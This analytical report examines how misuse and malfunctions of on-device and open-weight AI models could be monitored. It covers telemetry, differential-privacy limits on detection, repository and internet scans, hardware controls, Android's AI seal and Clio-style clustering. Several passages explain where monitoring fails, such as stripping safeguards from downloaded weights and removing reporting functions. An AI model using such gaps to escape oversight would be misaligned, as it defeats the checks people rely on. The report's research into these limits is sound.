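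The EU's temporary rules would not allow this kind of detector even for messages. Under these rules, software that scans text may look only for patterns that point to possible abuse, and must not be able to deduce the substance of what people write. A language model judges whether a request is dangerous by working out what the request means. The rules apply only to services through which people communicate with one another, so they do not settle what a vendor may do with requests to a local model. But lawmakers who accepted the scanning of private messages still tried to keep software from understanding them.

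The photographs Apple planned to check were also on their way to its servers, where it could have scanned them without any of this cryptography. A user who edits a picture on a phone and never uploads it has not handed it to anyone. Even a report limited to listed abuse images would therefore need a new channel out of the device. People who put the child first think that channel is justified, because a match with a listed photograph is strong evidence of a crime and involves very little guesswork. The same argument is much weaker for reporting people for what they type.

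## The view that models under their owner's control must be watched from outside

Every kind of telemetry described so far relies on a program that stays on the device and works as its maker intended. A phone maker can count on this for the model it manages because it also controls the phone's software. But anyone who controls both a downloaded model's weights and the machine it runs on can remove filters and reporting functions, or choose software that never had them. Telemetry from such models covers only people who agree to it, and few fraudsters will. Some people therefore want to look for misuse where models are distributed or where the harm occurs.

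*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a developer who publishes weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source. The framework was written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM 5.3. A company like Z.ai has an interest in calling monitoring impossible, since that spares it the work. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, also found that such developers often lack any practical way to detect misuse.

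Few users have the skill to alter a model, but this offers little protection because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. A developer also cannot add a monitor to copies that have already been downloaded. If a law required every model to report misuse from 2028, copies downloaded in 2026 would still run without reporting anything.

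The framework therefore puts much of the effort before release. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less for anyone to recover afterwards. They can also release a model in stages. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM 5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Even so, Epoch AI's test in October showed that the model could turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks.

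The argument is much weaker for malfunctions. Someone whose downloaded model drops a "not" from a doctor's letter has no reason to hide the error, and might switch on a reporting function that sends only counts. Reports from volunteers could reveal many common faults, even if most owners never took part.

### Opting out and false reports

Vendor-managed models have a milder form of the same problem if users can decline to share data. Suppose that one user in 1,000 uses a phone's writing tool for fraud, that 60% of honest users share statistics, and that only 5% of fraudsters do. Among the people who share, the rate of fraud is

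(0.001 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.6) ≈ 0.00008,

or about one in 12,000. The vendor would underestimate fraud by a factor of 12, and collecting data from more phones would not help, because the larger sample would have the same bias. The trend could mislead the vendor too. If news coverage of the system led half of the remaining fraudsters to opt out, the count would halve even though nobody had stopped committing fraud.

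A device can also report events that never happened. A fraud ring might submit thousands of false alarms so that the vendor loosens its filter, or a competitor might try to make a model look dangerous. Prio's proofs cannot detect these false reports. The attack is easiest when one computer can pose as thousands of phones.

Anonymous credentials, which WhatsApp uses for Scam Alert, make this harder without revealing who sent which report. A simple kind is a token with a blind signature, meaning that the issuer signs the token without seeing it. In the version based on RSA, a common signature scheme, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The numbers are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, modulo N, gives back the original number. The example uses N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, but a real N has hundreds of digits.

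1. The phone picks a random serial number and converts it with a public function into a number m, say 5. It also picks a random number r, say 2, and uses it to disguise m. It sends the issuer m · r^e = 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33.
2. The issuer checks that the request comes from a genuine phone that has not used up its allowance, perhaps one token a day. It signs the 7 by raising it to the power d, which gives 28 modulo 33.
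3. The issuer's answer equals m^d · r, so the phone divides 28 by 2 and gets 14, a valid signature on the 5.
4. Later, the phone attaches the serial number and the 14 to a report. The server computes 14³ = 2,744, which is 5 modulo 33, and accepts the report if nobody has used that serial number before.

The issuer saw only the 7 and the 28. Any token could have produced that 7 with a suitable r, so even an issuer that also runs the server cannot link the report to the phone from these numbers. It could still link reports to a phone by giving that phone a unique key and watching for signatures made with it. Phones therefore need a way to check that they all have the same key, such as a transparency log.

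The tokens limit how many reports a phone can send, but they don't ensure that the reports are true. A group of attackers with 1,000 real phones could still send 1,000 false reports a day, which would barely change a total of a million but would far exceed a total of 20. The issuer also needs a way to tell devices apart. A phone maker can recognise its own phones, but the maker of a desktop program that works without accounts cannot easily distinguish 1,000 owners from one owner with 1,000 copies.

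### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can look for signs of misuse without relying on the device. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring altered models that people publish, studying misuse of similar cloud models, and sharing warnings about incidents. They say these methods "do not close the visibility gap" but can reveal kinds of misuse.

Repositories, the websites from which people download models, are an obvious place to start monitoring. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the largest, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. A growing number are derivatives, or altered versions of someone else's model. Repositories record what people upload and how often others download it, and researchers can sometimes infer which original a derivative came from. A sudden rise in downloads of a version advertised as having no safeguards would be a useful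 warning. But it would not show whether the downloaders were criminals or safety researchers, and the repository would have no record of copies shared elsewhere.

A repository's operators also need to know which uses the developer prohibits. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, a page describing the model, but only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. More popular models were no better documented. A developer's restrictions may also disappear when someone uploads a derivative of the model.

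Tse and colleagues see repositories and hosting services as the main remaining points of control, where companies could check customers' identities and monitor use. Identity checks might deter some people, but they would also create a record of everyone who downloaded a powerful model, including people who wanted it for privacy.

Cloud providers can infer how people misuse local models from the misuse they see on their own services. If fraudsters keep asking a cloud model to imitate a certain bank, others are probably asking downloaded models to do the same. Since the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by a few months, cloud providers may see a new kind of misuse before local models can be used for it. Misuse in the cloud is a poor guide to the amount of local misuse, because people who fear detection have a reason to avoid cloud services. Providers that seal their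 servers, as Meta does for Incognito Chat, lose this source of information.

Marks in a model or its output can help trace the model. A watermark is a pattern in a model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words. A fingerprint is a hidden trait of the model itself, perhaps an unusual answer to a secret question, that lets its developer recognise a derivative. If the fake bank notice had a watermark, Ben's bank might learn which model wrote it, but not who used the model. An honest clerk's notice written with the same model could carry the same mark. Tse and colleagues say that both techniques are harder to sustain in open-weight models than in cloud services. A determined person can defeat them, so a missing mark proves nothing, but they make anonymous misuse harder.

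Internet scans come closest to counting the models that people are running. Ollama listens for requests on port 11434, a numbered channel for network connections. A standard installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but some common ways of setting up remote access open the port to the whole internet without a password. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this port on every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. They did this daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026 and lost three days of results. They asked each Ollama server that answered for its version number and a list of its models, but never sent a prompt.

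The number of servers found rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last. Over the whole year, the count reached 152,137 addresses, but 26% of these appeared on only one day, and half on no more than five. SentinelLABS's figure of 175,000 hosts, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in January, is also a running total, from 293 days of scanning. A persistent core of 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. Neither total measures how many models were running at once. Both may include some computers more than once, because a computer's address can change.

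Most of the servers whose location Xu and colleagues could identify were not on-device AI. Among the 43% of addresses with a registered name, 57% belonged to cloud or hosting companies and only 15% to residential internet providers. A home router normally hides the computers behind it, so the scan would miss a typical laptop. The most common model, SmolLM2 135M, is only 271 MB and is almost certainly too weak to write an attack on a browser. An investigator relying on a scan can also blame the wrong person, since a stranger can use an open server without its owner's knowledge.

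The study also suggests that a voluntary reporting function would spread slowly. Xu and colleagues looked at five known security flaws in Ollama. At most 2.9% of the addresses running a version older than the fix had upgraded by the end of the study. Newer versions arrived mainly when new servers replaced old ones. So if Ollama added telemetry to its next version, many existing servers would lack it even if nobody objected.

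The ten largest hosting companies accounted for 47% of the daily sightings in the scans, and Xu and colleagues propose that they warn customers whose servers are open. That would protect the customers but also hide their servers from future scans.

Harm reports cover models that no scan can reach. Whatever software the attacker used, Ben can send the fake notice to his bank, and Mozilla can learn of an attack on Firefox, without anyone searching a device. But the reports come after the damage, and they seldom identify the model. The notice could look the same whether the fraudster used a phone's writing tool, a downloaded model or no AI at all. A bank might see that fake notices had become more common and better written but be unable to tell how much local models had contributed.

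### Hardware that records or restricts use

If software cannot constrain a computer's owner, the chip might be able to. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models drives people towards unsupervised services and smuggled hardware, and would instead leave the weights open and build oversight into the chips. A chip might record training runs, or limit how much computing it does for software it cannot verify.

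*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 such mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Some of them would face obstacles on a home computer.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Obstacle on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider refuses service | Currently deployable | The owner does not need a cloud provider |
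| Inspectors visit the site | Currently deployable | There are too many homes, and they are private |
| A chip proves which software it is running | Near-term with existing enclaves; requires R&D to resist determined attackers | The owner can attack the chip directly |
| A chip counts its own operations | Requires R&D | The count does not show what the model wrote |
| A chip stops working unless someone renews its licence | Requires R&D | Chips already sold lack the switch |
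| Several parties must approve a training run | Speculative | The owner is using a finished model, not training one |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread. Proposals for these mechanisms mostly concern the large chips in data centres. Ansari warns that enclaves secure in a data centre may not be secure in a device an attacker can hold, and notes that researchers keep finding flaws in the enclaves of small devices.

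Ansari also argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. It would be enough for tampering to cost more than complying with the rules, or to leave traces an inspector could find. This could work for a treaty covering a few hundred data centres, but nobody inspects gaming computers for tampering.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates controls on models in use, but its ratings do not cover consumer hardware. They also assume a cooperative deployer (whoever runs the model) and a user with at most moderate skills. A cloud company can restrain its customers, but on a home computer the deployer and the user are usually the same person. A rating of "currently deployable" is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism would work there.

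Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, grants that a chip that checked for malicious use would free open-weight developers from any duty to monitor use, which they cannot do themselves. But Ball objects that it would amount to a government-mandated security vulnerability, and at worst a back door for watching all AI computing on the chip. As a precedent, Ball cites Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks, partly through wiretapping systems that the law had required. Ball also expects such chips could push some people into an underground market, since consumer hardware can already run sophisticated models.

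The strength of this objection depends on what the chip examines. A chip that inspected prompts would perform client-side scanning that the owner could not uninstall. One that only counted operations would expose much less, but it could not distinguish the fraudster's notice from the bank clerk's, because both might take the same amount of computing. A strict limit on operations would not solve the problem either. Ansari cites research showing that limits low enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt many legitimate uses.

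### Android's AI seal

Google is already building part of what a tamper-resistant monitor would need. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced the Android on-device AI seal on 7 October. The seal is a protected virtual machine, a separate computer simulated inside the phone, that holds personal data and the AI programs that use it. A program called a hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and keeps it from reading the virtual machine's memory. Google designed the seal to protect the data even if an attacker takes over all of Android.

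Suppose Ann asks an assistant what she is doing on Thursday. The assistant can search a database of her emails and appointments inside the vault, and a model there can write the answer. Controls on what leaves the vault are meant to release only that answer, so malicious software elsewhere on the phone might see the answer but not the emails behind it. A working example of the database already exists, but running models in the vault depends on future integration with AICore, the service that runs Gemini Nano.

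Google presents this isolation as protection for the user's data, but it could also protect a monitor from the user. If the phone's maker put a misuse detector in the same isolated environment as the model, the detector could read every request to that model, and even a user with full control of Android could not alter the detector. The maker could use remote attestation to check that the detector was running. If the user blocked the detector's reports, the maker could have the model stop working until the reports got through.

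The vault could serve the user or an outside observer, depending on who chose the programs inside it and who set the rules for what could leave. The exit that lets out Ann's answer could also let out a noisy count of refusals, or her name and a transcript. People who want detection to stay with the user could welcome the vault as a safe place for a scam detector but reject a detector that reported to anyone else.

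Such a monitor would make telemetry from a vendor-managed model much harder to remove, but it would cover only the model inside the vault. The owner of a downloaded model could run it in an ordinary app. To prevent that, Android would have to recognise and block every model outside the vault, and the owner could still run the model on a laptop.

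## What totals can detect: common malfunctions and rare misuse

Anyone who proposes that only totals leave the device has to show that totals reveal enough to be useful. Whether they do depends mainly on how many phones a problem affects. Differential privacy barely changes the count of a fault that affects one phone in a hundred, but it hides a single person misusing the system among millions because it is designed to hide any individual.

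### Why a private total cannot identify an offender

Suppose an investigator studies a published total and decides whether to flag Ann as a fraudster. Any rule for deciding comes down to a set S of results that lead to a flag. Let D be the collected data if Ann's phone recorded a fraud, and D′ the same data if it did not. The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance of flagging Ann if she is guilty, Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The false positive rate (FPR) is the chance of flagging her if she is innocent, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these names into the definition of differential privacy gives

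TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a rule that flags 1% of innocent people can flag at most about 2.7% of guilty ones. Among 10 million people, 100 of them fraudsters, such a rule would flag about 100,000 innocent people and, on average, fewer than three fraudsters, compared with one if 1% of the population were picked at random.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that the converse also holds. If every possible rule obeys this inequality, and also obeys it with guilt and innocence swapped, then the procedure is differentially private. Better engineering cannot remove the limit, because a system that let someone reliably pick out one offender would not be differentially private at that ε. Auditors can also use the bound to check an operator's claimed ε. As *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026)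 explains, if a test beats the bound, the true ε must be higher than claimed.

The same limit holds when each phone adds its own noise. At ε = 1, a phone sends the true answer about 73% of the time, so a server that flagged every phone sending "yes" would catch about 73 of the 100 fraudsters, along with 2.7 million innocent people.

A large ε gives people much weaker protection. At ε = 5, the two inequalities together would allow a rule that flags 1% of innocent people to flag up to 99% of guilty ones. In the enclave system of Cheu and colleagues, a person who uploads five times to the same total, each time at ε = 1, could be left with only this weaker protection. An investigator who did not know what the other phones had reported would do much worse than the 99% limit. But a vendor cannot choose a high ε to expose offenders and still promise strong protection to everyone else, because the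 same noise protects both groups.

### How many phones a problem must affect

A total may show that misuse is happening even if it cannot identify who is responsible. Suppose 10 million phones report, at ε = 1, whether their users have tried a particular prompt known to defeat the model's safeguards. Normally nobody has, so the safety team investigates only if the published total is more than three standard deviations of the noise above zero, to keep false alarms rare.

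If each phone adds noise, the randomised-response formula gives a standard deviation of about 3,000, so about 9,000 people would have to try the prompt before the total stood out. Even then, the team would notice only about half the time, because the noise is as likely to lower the total as to raise it. If noise is instead added once to the finished total, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and five people are enough.

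The figure of five applies only to a pattern that the team has listed in advance. The team can publish a count for a listed prompt even when the count is zero. An unlisted prompt is different, because its mere appearance in the results would show that somebody had typed it. The software must therefore withhold it until its noisy count exceeds a threshold, τ. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the formula

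τ = (1/ε) · ln[(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / ((e^ε + 1)δ)],

rounded up to a whole number. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ the threshold is 18, so a new prompt needs about 19 phones. A prompt on only one phone then has less than one chance in 100 million of appearing. If each phone may submit five different prompts, the software has to divide ε and δ by five, and a new prompt needs about 90 phones.

A safety team would also want more than one report a year. If 52 weekly releases share a total ε of 1 equally, the noise in each becomes 52 times larger, and a known prompt must appear on about 220 phones in a single week to be detected. If designers accept a small δ, however, adding up the ε values overstates the privacy loss. A theorem by Kairouz and colleagues would allow each release an ε of 1/36 with a total δ below 10⁻⁸, which lowers the number of phones needed to about 150.

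| What the team counts among 10 million phones | Where the noise is added | Standard deviation of the noise | Phones needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known pattern, once | On each phone | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| A known pattern, once | To the total | 1.4 | 5 |
| A known pattern, in 52 weekly totals that share ε = 1 | To each total | 74 | 220 |
| An unknown pattern, once, at δ = 10⁻⁸ | To the total | 1.4 | 19 |

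The vendor could instead use ε = 1 every week, and five phones would again be enough. But after a year, the formal limit for someone whose phone reported every week would be ε = 52, which gives no practical protection.

### When the detector's mistakes hide more than the noise

These figures assume that detection on the phone is error-free. That is reasonable when looking for exact copies of a listed prompt, but recognising fraud takes judgement. If a fraud detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people's phones, it will produce about 10,000 false flags among 10 million phones, and 100 real fraudsters will raise the total to about 10,100.

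The number of false flags varies by chance, typically by about √10,000 = 100, so the real cases look like an ordinary fluctuation. This would be true even if the vendor published exact totals, since the central noise of 1.4 makes practically no difference.

The team would also have to know the detector's error rate very precisely. If the rate rose from 0.100% to 0.101%, perhaps because a news report led people to paste scam messages into their phones and ask about them, that would add as many flags as the 100 fraudsters did. Even if the error rate never changed, 100 cases would reach three standard deviations only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent person's phone in 9,000. Five cases would stand out only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one of the 10 million phones.

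Misuse that spreads is much easier to detect. If a new fraud technique spread and the detector flagged 5,000 more phones in a month, the total would rise from about 10,000 to 15,000, far more than chance could explain. With noise added on each phone, though, the team could easily miss even this increase, because 5,000 is less than twice the typical error.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Common malfunctions suit totals better. Suppose a million phones run version 12 of a summariser and another million run version 13, and each phone reports whether the summariser failed that day. The failure rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, so the count goes from 10,000 to 11,000. Chance alone gives the difference between the two counts a standard deviation of

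√(1,000,000 × 0.010 × 0.990 + 1,000,000 × 0.011 × 0.989) ≈ 144.

The 1,000 extra failures are therefore about seven standard deviations, and adding central noise at ε = 1 leaves that figure almost unchanged. Adding noise on each phone instead raises the standard deviation of the difference to about 1,360. The 1,000 failures are then 0.7 standard deviations, so the maker would probably miss the fault.

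With local noise, the maker would need about 17 million phones on each version to reach three standard deviations. Google could have that many phones with Gemini Nano, but few small developers could.

Overall totals can also hide a serious fault in a small group. If 5,000 of the million phones on each version are set to Welsh, and version 13 fails on 5% of them instead of 1%, the fault adds 200 failures, which is only 1.4 standard deviations in the overall count. In a separate count for Welsh, failures rise from 50 to 250, an increase of nearly 12 standard deviations even with central noise. Separate counts by language do not reduce privacy, because each phone contributes to only one of them. With local noise, the increase in the Welsh count would be only about two standard deviations.

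The new model may not be the cause of a difference between versions, because people who install updates early may have newer phones or different habits. The maker can rule out this explanation if each phone randomly selects its version, as happens when Meta compares two versions of its scam detector.

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) proposes a standard record for comparing releases of the AI features built into operating systems. It is intended for groups of managed devices, such as the phones a company gives its staff. Each record contains the software build, region, policy in force, task type, event type and a coded label for anyone who received data. It leaves out messages, screenshots and anything the model inferred about the user.

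Suppose an update makes a meeting assistant send notes to an outside translation service. An analyst would compare the old and new builds while holding region, policy and task fixed. The translation service would appear as a recipient only in the new build. The analyst would then check whether users received a notice and whether anyone had reviewed the change.

Chung and Badhe also want each record to show whether a device observed an event, the event is missing, or nobody tried to collect it. Otherwise, if version 13 crashed so completely on 2,000 phones that they stopped reporting, a simple count of reported failures could fall while the software got worse. The proposed system would compare the reports with a list of devices expected to report, and would not count a missing report as a success.

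The proposal is only a design so far. Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, collected no events from devices and did not measure how well the method detects problems or what resources it needs to run. The method withholds results for small groups but does not add noise, so comparing two totals could still expose one person. It would catch new data flows more readily than wrong answers.

### Errors that do not look like errors

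Apple's notification summaries show how a count of failures can miss a wrong answer. In December 2024, the feature condensed several BBC news alerts on an iPhone into one notification with the false news that a man charged with murder had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. More false headlines came to light in the following weeks, including one that named the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

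The software produced fluent text and no error message, so a count of crashes or refusals would not have changed. The BBC could recognise the mistake because it had written the original alerts and its readers could send it screenshots. Nobody can catch a mistake about a private letter this way, because the doctor who wrote to Ann never sees the text her phone produced from it.

A second model that grades summaries inside an enclave, as Google's researchers have suggested, could make such mistakes countable. The grader does not need to be very accurate. Suppose it recognises 80% of bad summaries, wrongly marks 2% of good ones, and checks one summary from each of a million phones on each version. If the true error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, the number of marked summaries rises from about 27,800 to 28,580. This increase is more than three standard deviations, even though most of the marked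 summaries are fine.

An imperfect grader works here because its false positives appear in both totals and largely cancel out. They would not cancel if version 13's writing style caused the grader to make more mistakes. If it wrongly marked 2.1% of good summaries instead of 2%, the increase would add about 990 marks and look like a worse fault than the real one. People would have to check a sample of summaries from volunteers to tell a real fault from a change in the grader's error rate.

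### Patterns that nobody has defined

A new kind of misuse may not fit any category the safety team already counts. Anthropic built Clio to find such patterns in conversations with Claude, its cloud model. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). The software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups that contain too few people or conversations. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

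Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that nobody would have noticed in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but Anthropic found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to discover that its safety classifiers had wrongly flagged people who asked for help with job applications or the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

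However, Anthropic had to give up some of Clio's privacy protections to act against accounts. When its safety team uses the system, small groups stay in the results, no model removes summaries with private information, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Removing privacy protections would therefore not be enough for such a system to find a lone offender.

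Clio's ordinary protections depend on language models following instructions, so they carry no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that such protections can leak private information. Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to provide that guarantee. Urania adds noise when it groups conversations and when it estimates each group's size, and it skips groups that appear too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining group, has a model pick up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final summary receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations.

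Anthropic had not published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They varied the strength of the privacy protection and measured how many topics from the unprotected summaries also appeared in the protected ones. Total ε ranged from about 17 at the loosest setting to 5 at the strictest.

| Setting | Total ε | Groups found | Topics that survived |
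|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 17 | About 3,700 | 72% |
| Strictest | 5 | About 300 | 8% |

By the detection bound, even ε = 5 is a weak guarantee, so most of the topics disappeared before the protection became strong. The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, not everything a person has said. Part of the loss came from the design itself, since 9% of topics went missing even when Liu and colleagues added no noise. They think the method may systematically leave out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. Small groups of conversations are the most likely to disappear, and a new form of misuse would usually start as a small group.

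Language models acting as judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62 to 70% of comparisons, but this is poor evidence that the summaries were useful. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the unprotected system filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A safety analyst could do little with the second label. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the loss of detail more readily.

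Better methods can recover some of it. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested several systems by having a model answer factual questions about a collection of conversations using only each system's private results. At ε = 1, the model answered 6% of the questions correctly with Urania's results, 45% with those of a method based on Google's enclave system, and 63% with those of the new system, SHIP. SHIP builds a table of categories based on the questions analysts want to answer. It takes the common categories from the data and has a language model suggest others that the noise may have hidden.

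The test favoured SHIP because SHIP was designed for questions known in advance and the correct answers used its three-level category structure. SHIP also scored lower at ε = 5 than at ε = 1, despite less noise, so small differences between scores mean little. But the gap between SHIP and Urania is large enough to suggest that much of Urania's loss came from its method rather than from differential privacy itself.

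SHIP still performed poorly on sequences. When Chen and colleagues used it to record the order in which conversations moved between topics, it mostly missed the longer paths at ε = 10. A particular sequence of six topics may be rare even when each topic is common. A person who assembles an attack through a series of ordinary-looking questions would also produce a rare sequence of common topics.

Designers who put privacy first may regard hiding rare events as a success. *AlignDP* (2025), a proposal for language model telemetry, deliberately hides rare events and reports common ones with local noise. That would suit a company that wants to know which features people use, but a team looking for new misuse would lose the events it most wants to see.

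The team could instead count unusual requests without describing them. Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, after concluding that finding outliers and protecting privacy are "intrinsically conflicting tasks". They call a record an outlier if fewer than k others lie within a set distance of it. Counting outliers privately is difficult because one person's data can change whether many other people's records are outliers. A request may count as ordinary only because Ann made a similar one, and it would become an outlier if her data were removed.

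The noise must be large enough to hide all these changes at once. If the software compares requests on a single measurement and k is 10, one person can change the count by up to 21. At ε = 1, the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 30 instead of 1.4, and about 90 outliers would have to appear before the total stood out. Using more measurements requires even more noise. Okada and colleagues reduced the noise by adjusting it to the data collected, since the worst case seldom occurs. They could then estimate how many outliers there were and which measurements made them unusual, but still not whose they were.

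### Protecting only the innocent

According to *DPOAD* (2022), researchers who wanted to identify individual outliers have had to relax differential privacy. One proposal, which *PCOR* (2021) attributes to Böhler and colleagues, gives outliers less protection on the grounds that they are faulty systems or sensors that need to be found. That reasoning suits sensors better than people's phones, where the most unusual requests could come from a criminal or from someone with a rare disease.

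*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) proposes removing privacy protection only from a search's targets, such as terrorists or people carrying a dangerous infection, instead of from everyone who is unusual. Everyone else keeps the mathematical guarantee of privacy. The bound on detection then no longer applies to targets, so a search may publish their names.

The private information in their model is who has been in contact with whom. The search begins with one known target and works as follows:

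1. Investigators check that person's contacts, then the contacts of every further target they find, until they run out of new contacts to check.
2. To find a separate group of targets, they score everyone they have not yet checked, for example by the number of contacts each person shares with the known targets.
3. They add noise to the scores and check the people with the highest scores first, until they find another target.
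4. They return to the first step with the new target.

The noise protects people who link two groups. If Ben, who is innocent, knows both a convicted fraudster and an undiscovered one, his connection to them raises the undiscovered fraudster's score. Without noise, the order in which investigators found their targets could reveal whom Ben knew. If investigators find k separate groups, the total privacy loss is (k − 1)ε, regardless of how many people they check.

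Kearns and colleagues tested the search on real networks of film actors and scientific co-authors, using computer-assigned targets. When most targets belonged to one connected group, the private search found almost as many as the same search without noise. The gap was wider when the targets formed several medium-sized groups. When the targets were scattered in small groups, both searches found few of them. The method could therefore help against an organised fraud ring, but not against someone acting alone with a phone's writing tool.

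It also assumes that the agency running the search already holds everyone's contact data and can, with some effort, determine for certain whether a person is a target. On-device AI is meant to prevent both. Confirming that someone misused a local model would probably require examining their phone or reading their requests.

Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could satisfy their definition perfectly by investigating the entire population, because the results would then not depend on anyone's contacts. They reject this as too expensive and probably indefensible, so they limit the number of investigations. Under the definition itself, however, being investigated is not a loss of privacy. The definition limits what the list of targets reveals about innocent people's contacts, but not how many innocent people the agency may search. Abelson and colleagues object to scanning mainly because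 it searches innocent people.

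## How often detectors are wrong, and what an error costs

Any search that reports individuals will report some innocent people. The number depends on both how rare the offence is and how good the detector is.

Suppose 10 million people use a phone's writing tool and 100 of them use it for fraud. A detector catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If every flag leads to a report, the system reports 90 fraudsters and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one report in 100 is true. If the detector wrongly flags only one innocent person in a million, the system reports about 10 innocent people, and about 90% of the reports are true.

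In general, let π be the share of people who are offenders, t the share of offenders the detector catches and f the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. Then the share of reports that are true is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, f matters far more than t. Catching all 100 fraudsters instead of 90 would add only ten true reports, and there would still be 10,000 false ones. For half the reports to be true, f has to fall to about πt, which here means falsely reporting one innocent person in 110,000.

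This calculation uses an error rate per person, but developers usually test detectors on single items, and each person produces many. If errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags one in a million harmless requests will flag about 0.1% of people who make 1,000 such requests each. That is enough to produce the 10,000 false reports again.

### What companies and police count as an error

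The best official figures come from the scanning of messages and photographs for child sexual abuse. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the errors that companies reported for 2023 and 2024 under the EU's temporary rules. Each company chose its own way of counting. The German police instead judge the reports they receive by whether the content is relevant under criminal law.

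| Who counted | What counts as an error here | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, for matches with known material | A flagged item that a human reviewer did not confirm | 1.14% | 0.54% |
| Meta | An item restored or an account penalty reversed, as a share of all items acted on | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Yubo, a social app, for new images and grooming | A flagged case on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |
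| German federal police | A report that is not criminally relevant in Germany | 50% | 48% |

These figures give the share of flags or reports that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that a detector flags. The two can differ greatly. If the detector from the first example, with its 0.1% error rate, were used on a service where one person in 100 is an offender, only about 10% of its reports would be false, compared with 99% when offenders are one in 100,000. Yubo's 13% is therefore a poor guide to how the same software would perform on everybody's phone.

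Google's percentages are also based on small numbers, with 18 errors among 1,576 flagged items in 2023 and 10 among 1,834 in 2024. Meta's figure includes only mistakes it corrected after an appeal. Users appealed Meta's action on about 76,900 items in 2024, and Meta restored about 1,800 of them, or 2.3%. If Meta was wrong equally often about the items nobody appealed, the true error rate would be about 20 times the published one. The true rate is probably lower than that, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some innocent people will not have appealed.

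The German figures look far worse than those of the companies. Germany's interior ministry, federal police and government commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025) counted 205,728 reports in 2024 from NCMEC, the American organisation that collects them from companies, and 106,353 of these were criminally relevant. The government later told the Bundestag (2025) that 89,336 out of about 180,000 were criminally relevant in 2023.

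Much of the gap may come from differences in rules and law rather than from faulty software. American companies apply their own rules and American law, so they can accurately report a picture that is not a crime under German law. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives do not involve crimes under Swedish law either. This is little comfort to the person reported, because a police officer has looked at their private pictures whether or not the software made a mistake.

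More recent figures are similar. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported in June that German police were still receiving over 500 reports a day and that about half were not criminally relevant. The number of reports had fallen only slightly after the EU's exemption for scanning lapsed in April, and the police could not connect the fall with the lapse. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had continued scanning, citing other legal grounds. This makes the EPP Group's estimate of up to 55,000 missed reports a day even harder to believe.

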